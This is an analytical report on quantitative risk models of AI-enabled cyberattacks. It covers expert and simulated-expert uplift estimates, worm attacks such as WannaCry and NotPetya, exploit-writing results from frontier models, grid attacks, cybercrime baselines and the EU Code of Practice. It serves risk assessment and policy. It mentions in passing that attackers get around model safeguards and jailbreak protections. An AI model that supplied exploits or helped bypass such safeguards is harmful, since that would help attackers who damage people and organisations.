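On this calculation, late-2025 AI multiplies the damage by about 2.5 and saturation multiplies it by nearly 6. Most of the individual changes are modest. For example, the chance of getting in rises from 60% to 66% with late-2025 AI and to 77% at saturation. But multiplied across nine stages, the changes raise the overall chance of success by 70% with late-2025 AI and more than double it at saturation.

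The full simulation gives lower typical values. With late-2025 AI, the most likely result is $103 million a year, with a 90% credible interval from $9 million to $1.7 billion. At saturation, the most likely result is $196 million, with an interval from $30 million to $2.9 billion. The $103 million is not comparable with the $102 million baseline, which comes from a different calculation, so their similarity does not mean that AI added nothing. The simulation's typical values are lower because many stages have a long tail of low values. For instance, the chance of getting malicious code to run could be as low as 10%. Multiplying several such stages gives a typical result well below the product of the most likely values.

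Mean annual harm is higher still, at around $450 million with late-2025 AI and $780 million at saturation if the simulated results are roughly lognormal. These figures are rough, but on all three summary measures, damage at saturation is about twice its late-2025 level.

We can be more confident about the ratio between the two amounts than about either one, even though the intervals are so wide that they overlap almost completely. Much of the uncertainty is about facts unrelated to AI, such as whether there are 5 or 30 groups of this kind, and an error there would affect the amounts at both levels by about the same factor.

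### Results across the nine scenarios

Murray and colleagues estimate that late-2025 AI raised expected annual harm in seven of the nine scenarios. The rise was largest for amateur fraudsters, because the simulated experts thought AI could already write convincing personal emails and gather information about victims. Harm was generally higher still when AI saturated the benchmarks. Outside the fraud scenario, the increases followed no clear pattern by type of attacker, so the results support neither the common view that AI mainly helps beginners nor the view that it mainly helps skilled attackers.

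Expected harm fell in the other two scenarios, espionage and ransomware at large companies. The simulated experts argued that today's AI tools could mislead or hinder skilled attackers. That is possible, but a capable spy agency could stop using a tool that made its work worse, as the simulated experts partly acknowledged.

The second cause is a statistical artefact. The baseline ranges often had a long upper tail, but the simulated experts tended to give narrower, more symmetrical ranges for the same quantity. Suppose a baseline has a most likely value of 20 and limits of 10 and 90, which give a mean of 30. If a simulated expert estimates that AI raises the most likely value to 21, but gives limits of 15 and 27, the new mean is 21. The model then records a 30% fall even though the most likely value rose slightly.

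The same effect appears in individual factors of at least three more scenarios, where increases in other factors outweighed it. It probably makes the reported uplift too small wherever the baseline distribution was skewed. To correct it, the researchers could ask by what multiple AI changes the baseline and apply that multiple to the whole distribution.

Murray and colleagues measure how much each of the four factors contributes to the increases using Shapley values, a standard way of dividing a joint result among its causes. Because the factors multiply, this amounts to comparing the logarithms of their increases. For the most likely values in the table above, the higher chance of success accounts for about 59% of the change with late-2025 AI, and the larger number of groups accounts for 20%. At saturation, the shares are 46% and 33%.

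No factor dominated in all nine scenarios. The number of attempts per attacker was never the most important factor, because the simulated experts thought the risk of arrest and a lack of infrastructure would hold attackers back. Among the stages of an attack, AI helped most with gaining access, running malicious code and causing the final damage, but this varied a lot between scenarios.

Two pairs of scenarios compare small and large targets to test whether AI lets attackers take on better-defended organisations. For ransomware, it apparently does not, since the number of groups attacking small firms rose but the number attacking large companies hardly changed. The evidence for power companies is mixed. More attackers went after the large ones, especially at saturation, but successful attacks on them rose by less than those on small ones. Simulated experts produced all these comparisons,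 so they are better treated as suggestions for further study than as findings.

### What the two benchmarks miss

Every estimate of uplift depends on results from Cybench or BountyBench, though neither is relevant to some factors. Murray and colleagues link ransom size to Cybench because some Cybench exercises involve cryptography, and results on those might indicate how well attackers can lock a victim's files. They concede that ransom size may have little to do with either benchmark. Many of the human experts found it hard to infer anything about ransom negotiations from a hacking exercise.

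The problem is most serious for email fraud, where the reported uplift is largest. Writing a convincing email is central to the attack, and neither benchmark tests it. The risk model would rate an AI system as almost harmless if it wrote perfect fraudulent emails but could not solve hacking exercises. The estimate for late-2025 AI may still be reasonable, because the simulated experts had information about what systems of that period could do. In that case, however, the benchmark score mainly indicates which generation of AI systems is being assessed.

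Using the score as a label works only as long as abilities improve together. One argument raised in the experts' discussion was that older models' abilities did, because most came from the same general training on text. A model that was better at programming was usually also better at negotiating. Developers now rely more on reinforcement learning, which can improve technical skills without improving persuasion. A link between hacking scores and ransom payments that held for 2024 models might therefore fail for 2026 models, even if the experts judged it correctly at the time.

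Another gap is that all nine models assume defenders stay as they are while attackers get better tools. Murray and colleagues justify this by arguing that attackers are likely to adopt AI faster. That may be true of a small firm with no security staff, but it is a poor assumption for saturation, because defenders will have had more time by then. The models also assume that attackers have full use of the AI. The researchers suggest multiplying by the chance that an attacker can get around the safeguards, but they left this factor out because people could still do so with leading models. Both choices bias the estimates upward, while the caution of the simulated experts probably biases them downward, and nobody has measured which effect is larger.

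The nine results also do not add up to the total cyber risk from AI, because the researchers had to define each attack narrowly to make the questions answerable. The $102 million baseline is for one scenario and covers about ten groups. It is at most about 0.1% of the worldwide cost of cybercrime, which the cyber report puts in the hundreds of billions of dollars a year. A developer deciding on a release would want to know about the rest, so GovAI's *Threat Modeling* series includes an estimate of global cybercrime damages.

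### The case for publishing the numbers

Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact figures, but think they can help with comparisons and setting priorities. Some of the results may not support even those uses. If changing the width of a range can turn a rise into a fall, the direction is also doubtful, at least in scenarios where the effect is small.

The main defence of these models is that published numbers let experts see exactly where they disagree. If one expert writes 12 groups and another writes 40, they can discuss the reasons. The pilot, for example, traced the gap between the two groups' estimates to whether success at isolated exercises carries over to real malware, which a study could test. In the small-firm model, a critic can see that one estimate of attempts changes tenfold depending on what "affiliate" means.

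Murray and colleagues add that numerical estimates, unlike vague statements, can turn out to be wrong. If a model predicts ten times as much damage and yearly losses stay the same, its builders know they must look for the mistake.

These are good reasons to publish, but they apply better to the model's inputs than to its structure. Experts could agree on every number in the table and still reject the total because they expect defenders to react or criminals to crowd into any attack that becomes profitable. They have little opportunity to say so when asked only about individual factors. Asking the same experts to estimate total damage as well would show how much of the disagreement is about the structure, and their estimates could be compared directly with totals built from the individual factors.

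### After the benchmarks run out

No revision of the nine estimates appears to have come out in 2026, although AI has changed a lot since the researchers made them. Cybench scores had risen from 12.5% for OpenAI's GPT-4o in May 2024 to about 55% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in late 2025. After another year of rapid progress, the best models have very probably saturated it. It is less clear whether they have saturated BountyBench, where the cyber report's best recorded result was 12.5%.

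If they have saturated both, the right-hand column of the table describes the present, and small-firm ransomware should be doing about twice the damage it would with late-2025 AI, provided that criminals can use the best models and defences have not improved. The risk model gives the same estimate for an AI system that barely completes the hardest tasks and one that completes them easily, so it can no longer help a developer decide whether the next release is more dangerous than the last.

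Murray and colleagues required a benchmark to leave room for models to improve, and Cybench did so for perhaps a year. Replacing it means asking experts for new estimates, because their earlier ones refer to particular tasks. Simulated experts could provide these quickly, but by the time a human panel finished, models might have little room left to improve on the new benchmark either. Anterola and colleagues use tests of complete attacks on a simulated company network, which should stay useful longer because researchers can make the network larger and better defended. These tests also require less guesswork from experts, because they resemble real attacks much more closely than puzzles about finding a hidden piece of text do.

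## Cyber models built from past attacks

Researchers at GovAI start from the most damaging cyberattacks on record, look for the ability that more people would need to repeat them, and estimate the harm if AI supplied it. The fullest example is GovAI's report on computer worms, by Halstead and Righetti. Benchmark-based models instead start from what an AI system can do and use experts' estimates of how much that would help criminals.

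A worm is malicious software that copies itself from one computer to the next without further work by the attacker. Halstead and Righetti consider only worms that wipe, encrypt or corrupt data on many machines, and they count only economic losses. They leave out espionage, physical sabotage and worms that rewrite their own code after release.

### WannaCry and NotPetya

By 2012 the US National Security Agency (NSA) had written a powerful exploit for Windows. An exploit is code that uses a software flaw to take control of a computer. The agency spied with it for at least five years, until a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers stole it along with other NSA tools. The NSA warned Microsoft, which released a patch on 14 March 2017, but many users were slow to install it. On 14 April the Shadow Brokers published the exploit.

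Four weeks later, North Korean hackers released WannaCry, which encrypted victims' files and demanded a ransom. It infected about 230,000 computers in seven hours. A researcher then found that it checked for a certain web address before encrypting anything, and he stopped most of the damage by registering that address. The ransom accounts received only about $250,000.

On 27 June, Russian hackers released NotPetya through accounting software that 80% of Ukrainian firms used. It looked like ransomware, but victims had no way to recover their data. About three quarters of its roughly 670,000 infections were in Ukraine. The rest included infections at multinationals such as the shipping firm Maersk, whose Ukrainian computers were connected to its networks elsewhere.

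The cost of both attacks is uncertain. For NotPetya, Halstead and Righetti rely mainly on an academic study that found $1.8 billion of losses at eight large firms and another $7.3 billion among their customers. This total may be too high because competitors probably gained some of the lost sales, or too low because it omits governments and all Ukrainian companies. Scaling up a Ukrainian minister's rough figure gives only $2.6 billion. Halstead and Righetti settle on about $10 billion.

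They found no systematic estimate of WannaCry's cost. If each infection had cost as much as a NotPetya infection, the total would be about $4 billion, which they treat as an upper limit. They use a figure of about $1 billion, which comes from scaling up the costs to English hospitals and depends on many subjective assumptions. This is at the low end, since a footnote that scales the hospital costs in proportion to the world economy gives $4.4 billion or more. The choice hardly affects the historical average, because NotPetya accounts for most of the historical total either way.

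Both attacks could have been far worse. Halstead and Righetti put the cost of a worm today at $10 billion to $150 billion. They give more weight to scenarios by the insurer Lloyd's, in which a global worm costs between $85 billion and $193 billion, than to extrapolating from WannaCry's spread. WannaCry was doubling about every 1.2 hours when the researcher stopped it, and another 13 hours at that pace would have cost almost $4 trillion. Halstead and Righetti reject this extrapolation because defenders would have disconnected machines and a firm that has already shut down loses little more when the rest of its computers fail.

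### The case for a single bottleneck

Halstead and Righetti conclude that the main obstacle to such worms is obtaining what they call an elite exploit. Such an exploit works without any action by the victim, lets the attacker run code remotely with at least administrator privileges, and affects software on more than 10 million systems.

Their main evidence is the timing. One dataset lists 15 major worm attacks from 1999 to 2008, and individual hackers probably launched about half of them. Email filters and automatic updates then made worms much harder to spread. The dataset lists only two later major attacks, WannaCry and NotPetya, and both came within eleven weeks of the leak.

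Prices and development times support the same conclusion. NSA analysts reportedly spent almost a year on the leaked exploit, and brokers now pay $1 million to $7 million for comparable ones. The component that encrypts or wipes a victim's files sells for about $1,000. Halstead and Righetti also had an AI model search Google's list of previously unknown flaws that attackers had used since 2020. The search found about nine elite exploits, all from states, spyware companies or a well-known security researcher's team.

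The same history suggests that building the rest of the worm is a second obstacle, at least when attackers have only a few weeks. For several weeks in 2017, anyone could download an elite exploit that still worked on many unpatched computers. There were probably tens of thousands of professional lone hackers, yet none of them produced anything like WannaCry. Even the North Korean team behind WannaCry made serious mistakes.

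It is also unclear whether a very damaging worm needs an elite exploit. NotPetya infected some patched computers using passwords it had collected from other computers. In the Lloyd's scenarios, the worm arrives by email and an employee has to open it, so the upper end of the damage range comes from attacks that do not meet the definition. Halstead and Righetti accept that attackers might combine several weaker exploits or trick users into helping, and that AI might make these routes possible sooner. The bottleneck they found applies to one type of worm, so a developer that tested only for elite exploits could miss the others.

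### Capability, willingness and damage

The risk model divides attackers into five types. For each type, it multiplies the chance that a member could build a worm by the chance that at least one member would want to release it that year. If *p* is this product for one type, the calculation is:

**expected damage from the first attack = [1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*₅)] × damage per attack**

The expression in square brackets is the chance that at least one type attacks. Adding the five chances would double-count years in which more than one type attacks. The model stops at the first major attack because that attack could prompt better security or inspire imitators.

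The table gives median estimates in the order authors / experts / superforecasters. Both capability columns assume a year of effort.

| Type of attacker | Someone willing | Can write an elite exploit | Can do everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist | 99 / 90 / 99% | 0 / 0 / 0% | 1 / 0 / 1% |
| Lone professional | 85 / 85 / 99% | 0.1 / 0 / 0.5% | 8 / 0 / 7% |
| Team of ten | 4 / 60 / 90% | 6 / 1 / 25% | 33 / 5 / 50% |
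| State such as North Korea | 4 / 57 / 18% | 33 / 27 / 70% | 100 / 55 / 95% |
| Leading cyber power | 3 / 35 / 5% | 95 / 94 / 95% | 100 / 98 / 99% |

Most people who would release a worm can't build one, while the states that can build one mostly have reasons not to release it. This is why cheap elite exploits would be so dangerous. But estimates of willingness differ for teams of ten, a type that includes both criminal gangs and terrorist groups. The paper's estimate is 4%, because such gangs have avoided indiscriminate attacks that would bring the police after them, while the superforecasters' estimate is 90%.

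A hand calculation with the authors' medians gives a 4% yearly chance of a major attack, with leading cyber powers responsible for about two thirds of it. The superforecasters' medians give 26% and the experts' 38%. The historical record of two attacks between 2009 and 2025 gives about 13%. The experts' figure looks too high, because at 38% a year the chance of no major worm in the eight years from 2018 to 2025 would have been about 2%.

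Estimates of capability differ less, partly because Halstead and Righetti moved theirs towards the survey's where the evidence was ambiguous.

### What the AI scenario adds

The capability condition is a hypothetical trial at the end of 2025 in which access to frontier AI lets 25% of moderately skilled lone hackers find flaws and write elite exploits within three months of full-time work. These hackers correspond to the lone professionals in the table, who are broadly competent in security and can spend up to $10,000 on an operation. By default, the AI model is open-weight and has no safeguards. The calculation also assumes that defenders gain nothing from it.

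Halstead and Righetti conclude that AI meeting this condition would add roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year to the expected damage from the first major worm. The next table uses their medians to show how much of this increase could come from lone professionals if every other type of attacker is unchanged.

| Lone professionals' abilities | Yearly chance of a major attack |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 4.2% |
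| 25% can write an elite exploit, 8% can do the rest | 5.8% |
| 25% can write an elite exploit, 50% can do the rest | 14% |
| 25% can write an elite exploit, all can do the rest | 25% |

The trial's result alone adds 1.6 percentage points. The simulation uses damages of $1 billion to $150 billion per attack, with a geometric midpoint of about $12 billion, so the added harm would be about $0.2 billion a year. If AI also removed the remaining obstacles, the added harm would be about $2.5 billion a year. To reach the published range, AI must also help with the rest of the worm or help other types of attacker, neither of which the trial measures. Both are plausible, because an AI system that writes excellent exploits is probably good at programming in general. A developer that used this capability threshold would benefit from testing the other tasks too.

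The model also assumes that all attackers of one type have the same ability, which biases the result in the opposite direction. A capability of 25% therefore means a 25% chance that every lone professional can write the exploit and a 75% chance that none can. In the AI scenario, however, a quarter of them can. Suppose AI has removed the other obstacles and an average of about 1.9 lone professionals a year want to release a worm, which gives the model's 85% chance that at least one wants to. If each has a separate 25% chance of succeeding, the chance of at least one success is 38%, compared with 21% in the model. Halstead and Righetti write in a footnote that a separate parameter for the number of attackers might have been better.

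### The survey's direct estimates

Halstead and Righetti ran a pilot survey with the Forecasting Research Institute. In July and August 2025, 13 superforecasters and 8 experts took part. A second wave in December and January had 13 superforecasters and only 4 experts, and the survey figures above for willingness and capability come from this wave. The experts were people the organisers could easily reach, and some had commented on drafts of the report. Respondents read a 16-page summary that left out the report's estimates, which avoided anchoring, but they could not discuss their answers.

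In the first wave, respondents also estimated the total risk directly.

| Median estimate for 2026 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a worm attack costing at least $10 billion, baseline | About 12% | About 5% |
| The same, if AI meets the condition | 41% | 15% |
| Expected damage from all such worms, baseline | $15 billion | $10 billion |
| The same, if AI meets the condition | $67 billion | $33 billion |

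The probabilities fit the risk model fairly well. With a typical loss of $30 billion per attack, the added risk comes to about $9 billion a year using the experts' medians and $3 billion using the superforecasters'. The estimates of total damage are much higher, with AI adding $52 billion according to the experts and $23 billion according to the superforecasters.

Halstead and Righetti find the baseline totals implausible because they are about ten times the historical average of roughly $1 billion a year. Much of the excess probably comes from extreme outcomes. The median expert gave a 0.095% chance that worms would cause between $1 trillion and $10 trillion in losses in 2026. Using the middle of that range, this probability adds about $5 billion to the expected loss, a third of the experts' $15 billion baseline. Even the bottom of the range is far above the $150 billion that Halstead and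 Righetti consider feasible. The three- to fivefold increase is more credible than the totals, since an expert who overestimates extreme losses will probably do so in both scenarios.

### Safeguards and early access for defenders

The survey compared unrestricted open-weight release with two alternatives. In one, developers keep their models closed, train them to refuse requests for exploits and protect them against jailbreaks. In the other, four large software companies and three groups of vetted security researchers get the unrestricted model four months before its open-weight release.

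The median expert and the median superforecaster expected both alternatives to reduce the risk, but respondents disagreed widely about how much. They thought refusals would mainly stop less skilled attackers, and many worried that a capable group could steal the model and sell exploits made with it. Several doubted four months was long enough to fix so many flaws, and some argued that the eventual open release would cancel much of the benefit.

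The question about closed models also included the very generous assumption that open-weight models would be no better than those of August 2024, so respondents were judging safeguards as if attackers had no good alternative.

The timing of patches matters for both policies. AI can speed up finding flaws, writing exploits and writing patches, but it does less to get people to install them. Halstead and Righetti think users of common software now install 90% of patches within two weeks to three months. They expect risk to rise most in the first two weeks to three months after a new model's release. In the longer term, risk could rise or fall, since developers can also use AI to remove flaws before they sell new software.

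### Counting costs for 6 to 12 months

An appendix to GovAI's worm report recommends that developers consider only the first 6 to 12 months of harm when they set capability thresholds for misuse. After that, attackers could get the same ability elsewhere, so the developer's safeguards would prevent little. If a capability adds $5 billion of harm a year and an open-weight equivalent appears after six months, safeguards on the original model can prevent at most about $2.5 billion.

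The appendix gives two reasons for expecting rivals to catch up this quickly. Open-weight models were about six months behind the frontier in 2025. The cost of reaching a given level of ability is also falling by a factor of about 3 to 17 each year, because better algorithms reduce the computation needed by a factor of 2 to 6 and a dollar buys 1.6 to 2.9 times as much computation as it did the year before. Models below the computing thresholds in current rules can therefore soon match regulated ones.

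This is a sensible way to measure what one company's safeguards achieve, but a poor way to measure the total harm from a capability. If every developer stops counting at the date it expects a competitor to catch up, nobody counts the later harm. The window also undercounts the benefit to defenders. The report estimates that they begin to benefit from AI-tested software about 6 to 12 months after a model's release, just as the count ends.

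### Claude Mythos and the missed dates

According to the report's summary, the median expert surveyed expected AI to meet the worm condition in 2031, and the median superforecaster expected 2029. A later chapter gives 2032 and 2030. Both pairs of dates began to look too late in April 2026, when Anthropic previewed Claude Mythos, which had found thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

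The larger change was in writing exploits. When Anthropic asked an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, to exploit a set of flaws in the Firefox browser, it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos produced 181 working exploits from the same flaws. In another test, Mythos produced exploits for 18 of 21 recently disclosed Windows flaws, the first within 31 minutes of the patch's release. This speed matters because, according to the report, the risk is likely to be highest while users are still installing patches.

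Halstead and Righetti call the forecasts conservative but do not think AI has met the condition. None of the exploits Anthropic described had all four features of an elite exploit. The closest worked on an operating system with too few users to qualify. Expert teams with large computing budgets had obtained these results, whereas the condition concerns moderately skilled individuals. Anthropic had also limited Mythos to about 150 vetted organisations, and the public version, Fable, had strong cyber safeguards. But Halstead and Righetti cannot rule out that an open-weight model as capable as Mythos and without safeguards would meet the condition.

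The restriction on access is a good reason to expect less harm, but it is little evidence of what the AI can do. A developer could give moderately skilled hackers the unrestricted model in a controlled trial and find that it meets the 25% condition before anyone else can use it. A capability threshold is most useful at that point, when it can still inform the decision to release. It cannot do so if it counts as crossed only after an unrestricted release.

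The gap in cyber ability between open-weight and closed models is roughly the same as the report's 2025 figure. The research group Epoch AI puts it at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026). The gap may be shorter on general benchmarks. Sebastian Raschka calculates in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best open-weight model is about three months behind the best publicly available closed models.

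If the cyber gap applies to Mythos, open-weight models would have reached the level of its April preview in October or November 2026. They may need longer, because Mythos was unusually far ahead in writing exploits. Still, limited access is now a much weaker reason to think the condition is unmet than it was in April. Only a trial with moderately skilled hackers would show how many of them could succeed with such a model.

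### The power grid has no single bottleneck

Modelers cannot always find a bottleneck. GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* considers an attack that does $100 billion of damage. At roughly $140 per person per day, this would take a blackout affecting around 100 million people for about a week, which would be about 10,000 times more disruptive than any recorded cyberattack on a grid. The United States has so far avoided a large-scale breach, according to *US grid grows more vulnerable to cyberattacks* (McDonnell, 2026), so modelers have no American equivalent of NotPetya to start from.

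The grid report examines two ways to cause such a blackout: physically damaging critical equipment, and setting off a chain of failures that the attacker then keeps going. Both would require attackers to coordinate many different skills against dozens or hundreds of targets. The main thing they lack is an organisation able to do this, and a leaked exploit would not provide one.

GovAI therefore considers the $100 billion attack a poor trigger for costly grid-specific safeguards. An AI system that let less skilled attackers carry out such an operation would probably be more dangerous in other ways, so other capability thresholds should come first. The leading cyber powers may already be able to carry out the attack but refrain outside wartime for fear of retaliation or escalation, so making it easier for them might change the risk very little.

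The report suggests that attacks causing $10 billion in losses would make more useful capability thresholds, since they seem much easier to carry out. At the same loss per person, such an attack would cut power to about 10 million people for a week. The worm and grid reports also imply different ways for a developer to test its models. Testing for worms can begin with one demanding task, but good results on separate technical tasks would reveal little about grid attacks unless the AI could also plan and run a long operation with many parts.

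### What a doubling of cybercrime would mean

GovAI's *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs* provides a baseline for damage from ordinary cybercrime, as distinct from rare events such as worms and blackouts. Earlier estimates ranged from tens of billions to tens of trillions of dollars a year, and some came from security companies with a commercial interest in high numbers. The researchers reviewed 27 of these estimates and then built a new one. They scaled up a British government survey of businesses to get about $200 billion in losses and response costs, and an American survey of individuals to get another $200 billion in direct losses. Spending on defence adds about $100 billion.

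The total is about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. It includes internet fraud as well as hacking, but not stolen intellectual property, damaged reputations or harm to national security. Victim surveys include crimes that nobody reported to the police. But scaling up from two rich countries is risky, since criminals may target poorer countries differently.

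A claim that AI will raise cybercrime by some percentage means little without such a baseline.

| Yearly losses today | Harm added by a doubling | Rise that would add $100 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $100 billion | 100% |
| $500 billion | $500 billion | 20% |
| $1 trillion | $1 trillion | 10% |

Some companies treat $100 billion of damage as the level that calls for extra safeguards. On the central estimate, a 20% rise in cybercrime would reach that level, and criminals might cause such a rise just by using AI to make their existing methods more efficient. At the low end of the interval, cybercrime would have to double.

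The estimated extra $1 billion to $10 billion a year from a worm is between 0.2% and 2% of the $500 billion baseline. If everyday fraud became slightly more effective, the added losses could therefore be larger on average than those from a worm. Companies' safety frameworks typically focus on single severe events, so they could miss harm that builds up through millions of small crimes.

Such harm would also be hard to detect afterwards. GovAI concludes that the available data are too incomplete to show a gradual rise caused by AI, and a 20% increase is much smaller than the uncertainty in the total. Because the total includes spending on defence, it could rise even if criminals stole less. Studies of AI's effect should therefore track losses and defence spending separately. GovAI also suggests looking for more direct signs, such as AI-written code in malware and discussion of AI tools on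 criminal forums.

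## What the EU Code of Practice and other rules demand

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models to assess and mitigate "systemic risks", such as large-scale threats to public health, security or fundamental rights. The Act presumes that a model is this capable if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. It does not specify how to assess these risks or how much risk is acceptable. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) describes a method that developers can follow, but leaves each developer to choose the acceptable level of risk and justify it in advance.

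The Commission published the Code on 10 July 2025. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls the safety chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must still meet Article 55 and can show in some other way that it does. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) says signatories get a presumption of conformity, but according to the Code itself, adherence is not "conclusive evidence of compliance".

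The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and older models have until August 2027 to comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the safety chapter's chairs said they expected it to concern only about 5 to 15 companies.

### From scenarios to a decision

A developer that follows the Code first writes scenarios of how each systemic risk could lead to harm (Measure 2.2). It models the risk with at least state-of-the-art methods (3.3) and estimates the probability and severity of the harm (3.4). It then applies acceptance criteria it set beforehand (4.1). It may develop, release or use the AI model only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards, restrict the model or withdraw it, and then repeat the assessment (4.2). It explains its decision in a report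 to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules (7.2).

The Code has much the same steps as a quantitative risk model, but connects them less strictly. In the 2024 proposal by Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, a company first decides how much harm it will accept, then uses that to help set its capability thresholds. Under Measure 4.1, a developer has to "take into account" its risk estimate when it judges whether a risk is acceptable, but the criteria for acceptability need not follow from the estimate. A developer could estimate a 5% yearly probability of catastrophe and still go ahead if it could justify that to the AI Office.

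The justification is the most demanding part on paper. The developer must explain in detail why the risks are acceptable, how large a safety margin it left, and under what foreseeable conditions the argument would fail. For example, if it argues that a model is acceptable because novices still fail at laboratory work, it has to update its report if a new trial shows novices succeeding. The report must also compare the model's risk with safeguards to its risk at full ability, which lets the AI Office see how far the argument depends on the safeguards.

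Developers must also forecast when their models will pass the highest capability level that any of their existing models has reached. The Code requires this forecast to be a range of dates or a probability distribution, but developers may describe deaths and financial losses in words. Capability forecasts have a poor record, as the missed date for the virology test showed.

### A close reading of Measure 4.1

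For each systemic risk, the developer defines "systemic risk tiers", which must be measurable and describe what a model can do. The developer may add other measures, such as the model's behavioural tendencies or an estimate of risk, but these cannot replace capabilities. Tiers are compulsory for four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. For any other systemic risk, the developer can use different criteria if tiers don't suit it.

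A risk threshold alone would therefore not satisfy the Code for biological or cyber misuse. A developer that promised to cause at most 100 expected deaths a year would still have to say which capabilities that limit allows. Anderljung was one of the Code's vice-chairs, and the Code resembles half of what he and his colleagues had proposed. It requires developers to set capability thresholds, but stating the level of harm that would help to set them is optional.

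At least one tier must lie above the model's current level. This keeps a company from running out of criteria, which has happened with the cyber risk models if AI has saturated their benchmarks. When a model reaches the highest tier, the developer can still continue by defining a higher one and adding safeguards, provided it judges the risk acceptable.

The developer must also leave a safety margin because the model may improve after the assessment, the tests may have missed some of its ability, and the safeguards may fail. The drafters don't specify its size. Active Site's laboratory trial, whose confidence interval reached a gain of 6.9 percentage points, shows how a developer might set one. If a tier began at a gain of ten points, a cautious developer could measure from the top of that interval and find a margin of about three points. This margin would cover chance variation in the trial,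 but not a better model or a jailbreak discovered later.

Measure 4.1 also applies to the "overall systemic risk" from a model, and capability tiers are badly suited to assessing that. A developer can add expected harms in the same unit, such as $5 billion a year from worms and $2 billion a year from ransomware, but can't add "scores above the average virologist" to "writes working exploits". A developer that takes the overall requirement seriously will therefore need risk estimates of some kind, even if its tiers don't include any.

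### Complying without a probability

METR's (2025) sample framework for the final Code defines tiers by capability. The simpler example below shows how a developer could go through all the steps for biological misuse without giving a probability of harm.

| Measure | What the developer writes |
|---|---|
| 2.2 Scenario | A person with no laboratory training uses the model to plan an attack and to ask why experiments fail |
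| 3.3 Risk model | A diagram of the stages of an attack, marking those where the model could help |
| 3.4 Estimate | "Probability: unlikely" and "impact: high" |
| 4.1 Tiers | Tier 1: the model beats the average virologist on a practical test. Tier 2: in a controlled trial, the model raises novices' success by ten percentage points |
| 4.1 Margin | Tier 2 counts as reached if the upper end of the trial's confidence interval is above eight points |
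| 4.2 Decision | The model is in Tier 1 and has refusals and monitoring, so the release goes ahead |
| 7.2 Justification | Novices still fail at laboratory work, and the safeguards stop most of those who try. A trial showing a gain above eight points would overturn this |

The estimate in the third row uses a format that the Code lists as acceptable. The tiers are measurable and describe capabilities, and the model has not reached the higher tier.

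A reader of this framework still could not tell how much harm the developer will accept, because "unlikely" fits risks of different sizes. In Righetti's model, AI that gives novices the ten-point gain adds about 0.9 percentage points to the yearly probability of an epidemic, or 0.16 points with the lower estimate of willingness from his appendix, and the word fits both increases. A developer could be clearer by using another format on the same list, which combines a range of percentages with a range of damage in euros.

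The AI Office might reject a framework as thin as this one. It could argue that two adjectives are not a state-of-the-art estimate now that researchers have published quantitative models, or that the justification lacks detail. The developer would have a good case in reply, because Measure 3.4 expressly allows qualitative estimates. Companies also have some influence over the standard, because the glossary defines "best practice" as the methods that providers accept as best.

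### What changed after the third draft

The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) came out in March 2025, four months before the final text.

| | Third draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Commitments on safety and security | 16 | 10 |
| Role of the acceptance criteria | They "inform" the decision to proceed | The developer proceeds only if the risks are acceptable |
| Tiers | The developer separates acceptable from unacceptable tiers | The developer explains how it uses tiers to judge acceptability |
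| Protection of model weights | At least level 3 on RAND's security scale | A goal that the developer sets |

The final wording on the decision is stricter. If the criteria only informed the decision, a company could treat them as one consideration among several and release a model that failed them. Under Measure 4.2, releasing that model would break the company's commitment.

The final text is looser about the levels themselves. LexisNexis (2025) reports that the third draft already gave developers more freedom in how they met the Code's aims and dropped its performance indicators, but still had them mark some tiers as unacceptable. The final text drops that label. The drafters also removed their own minimum of RAND's level 3, which means protection against well-resourced criminals and other non-state attackers. The final text cites RAND's report only as an example of relevant guidance.

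Companies also don't have to apply the security commitment to a model that is less capable than at least one open-weight model. A thief would gain little by stealing a model worse than one anyone can download. But if open-weight models are six to seven months behind the leading models, as Epoch AI estimates for cyber ability, the commitment may cover a leading model for only about that long.

Industry had pushed for a simpler Code. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, a paper in the German parliament's lobbying register, called parts of the draft too complex, inflexible and beyond what the Act requires.

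The third draft probably didn't require a stated probability either. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)*, written for that version, sets the unacceptable biological tier at a model that "significantly" raises non-experts' chances of success with weapons able to kill more than 100 people. Three of its six cyber scenarios involve losses of $10 billion or more. These descriptions give the size of the harm but not how often it would happen. The framework also lists Cybench among its tests but states that "there is not a clear mapping" from such scores to real-world harm.

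### How much the tiers constrain a developer

AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* regards the tiers as a real constraint because companies must decide what risk is acceptable well before a release. The pressure to find a risk acceptable is greatest when a finished model is waiting and a competitor has just released one. The article also welcomes the requirement to estimate risk, since companies had typically looked only at capabilities.

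In a talk, *The EU Code of Practice*, Siméon Campos of SaferAI defends the Code's approach of specifying outcomes and leaving developers free to find better ways to reach them. That was reasonable in July 2025, because SaferAI did not publish its nine cyber models until five months later, and a method fixed by the Code in July would have been out of date almost at once.

*Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) criticizes the Code for giving developers "insufficient operational guidance" on how to turn measurable tiers into a working system of risk management. A month before the Code appeared, *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) proposed a more definite approach, in which each tier is a category of expected harm with safeguards fixed in advance. An outsider could then see whether one company tolerates ten times as much harm as another. Under the Code, two companies can set very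 different thresholds for the same risk, and there is no common unit for judging which is stricter.

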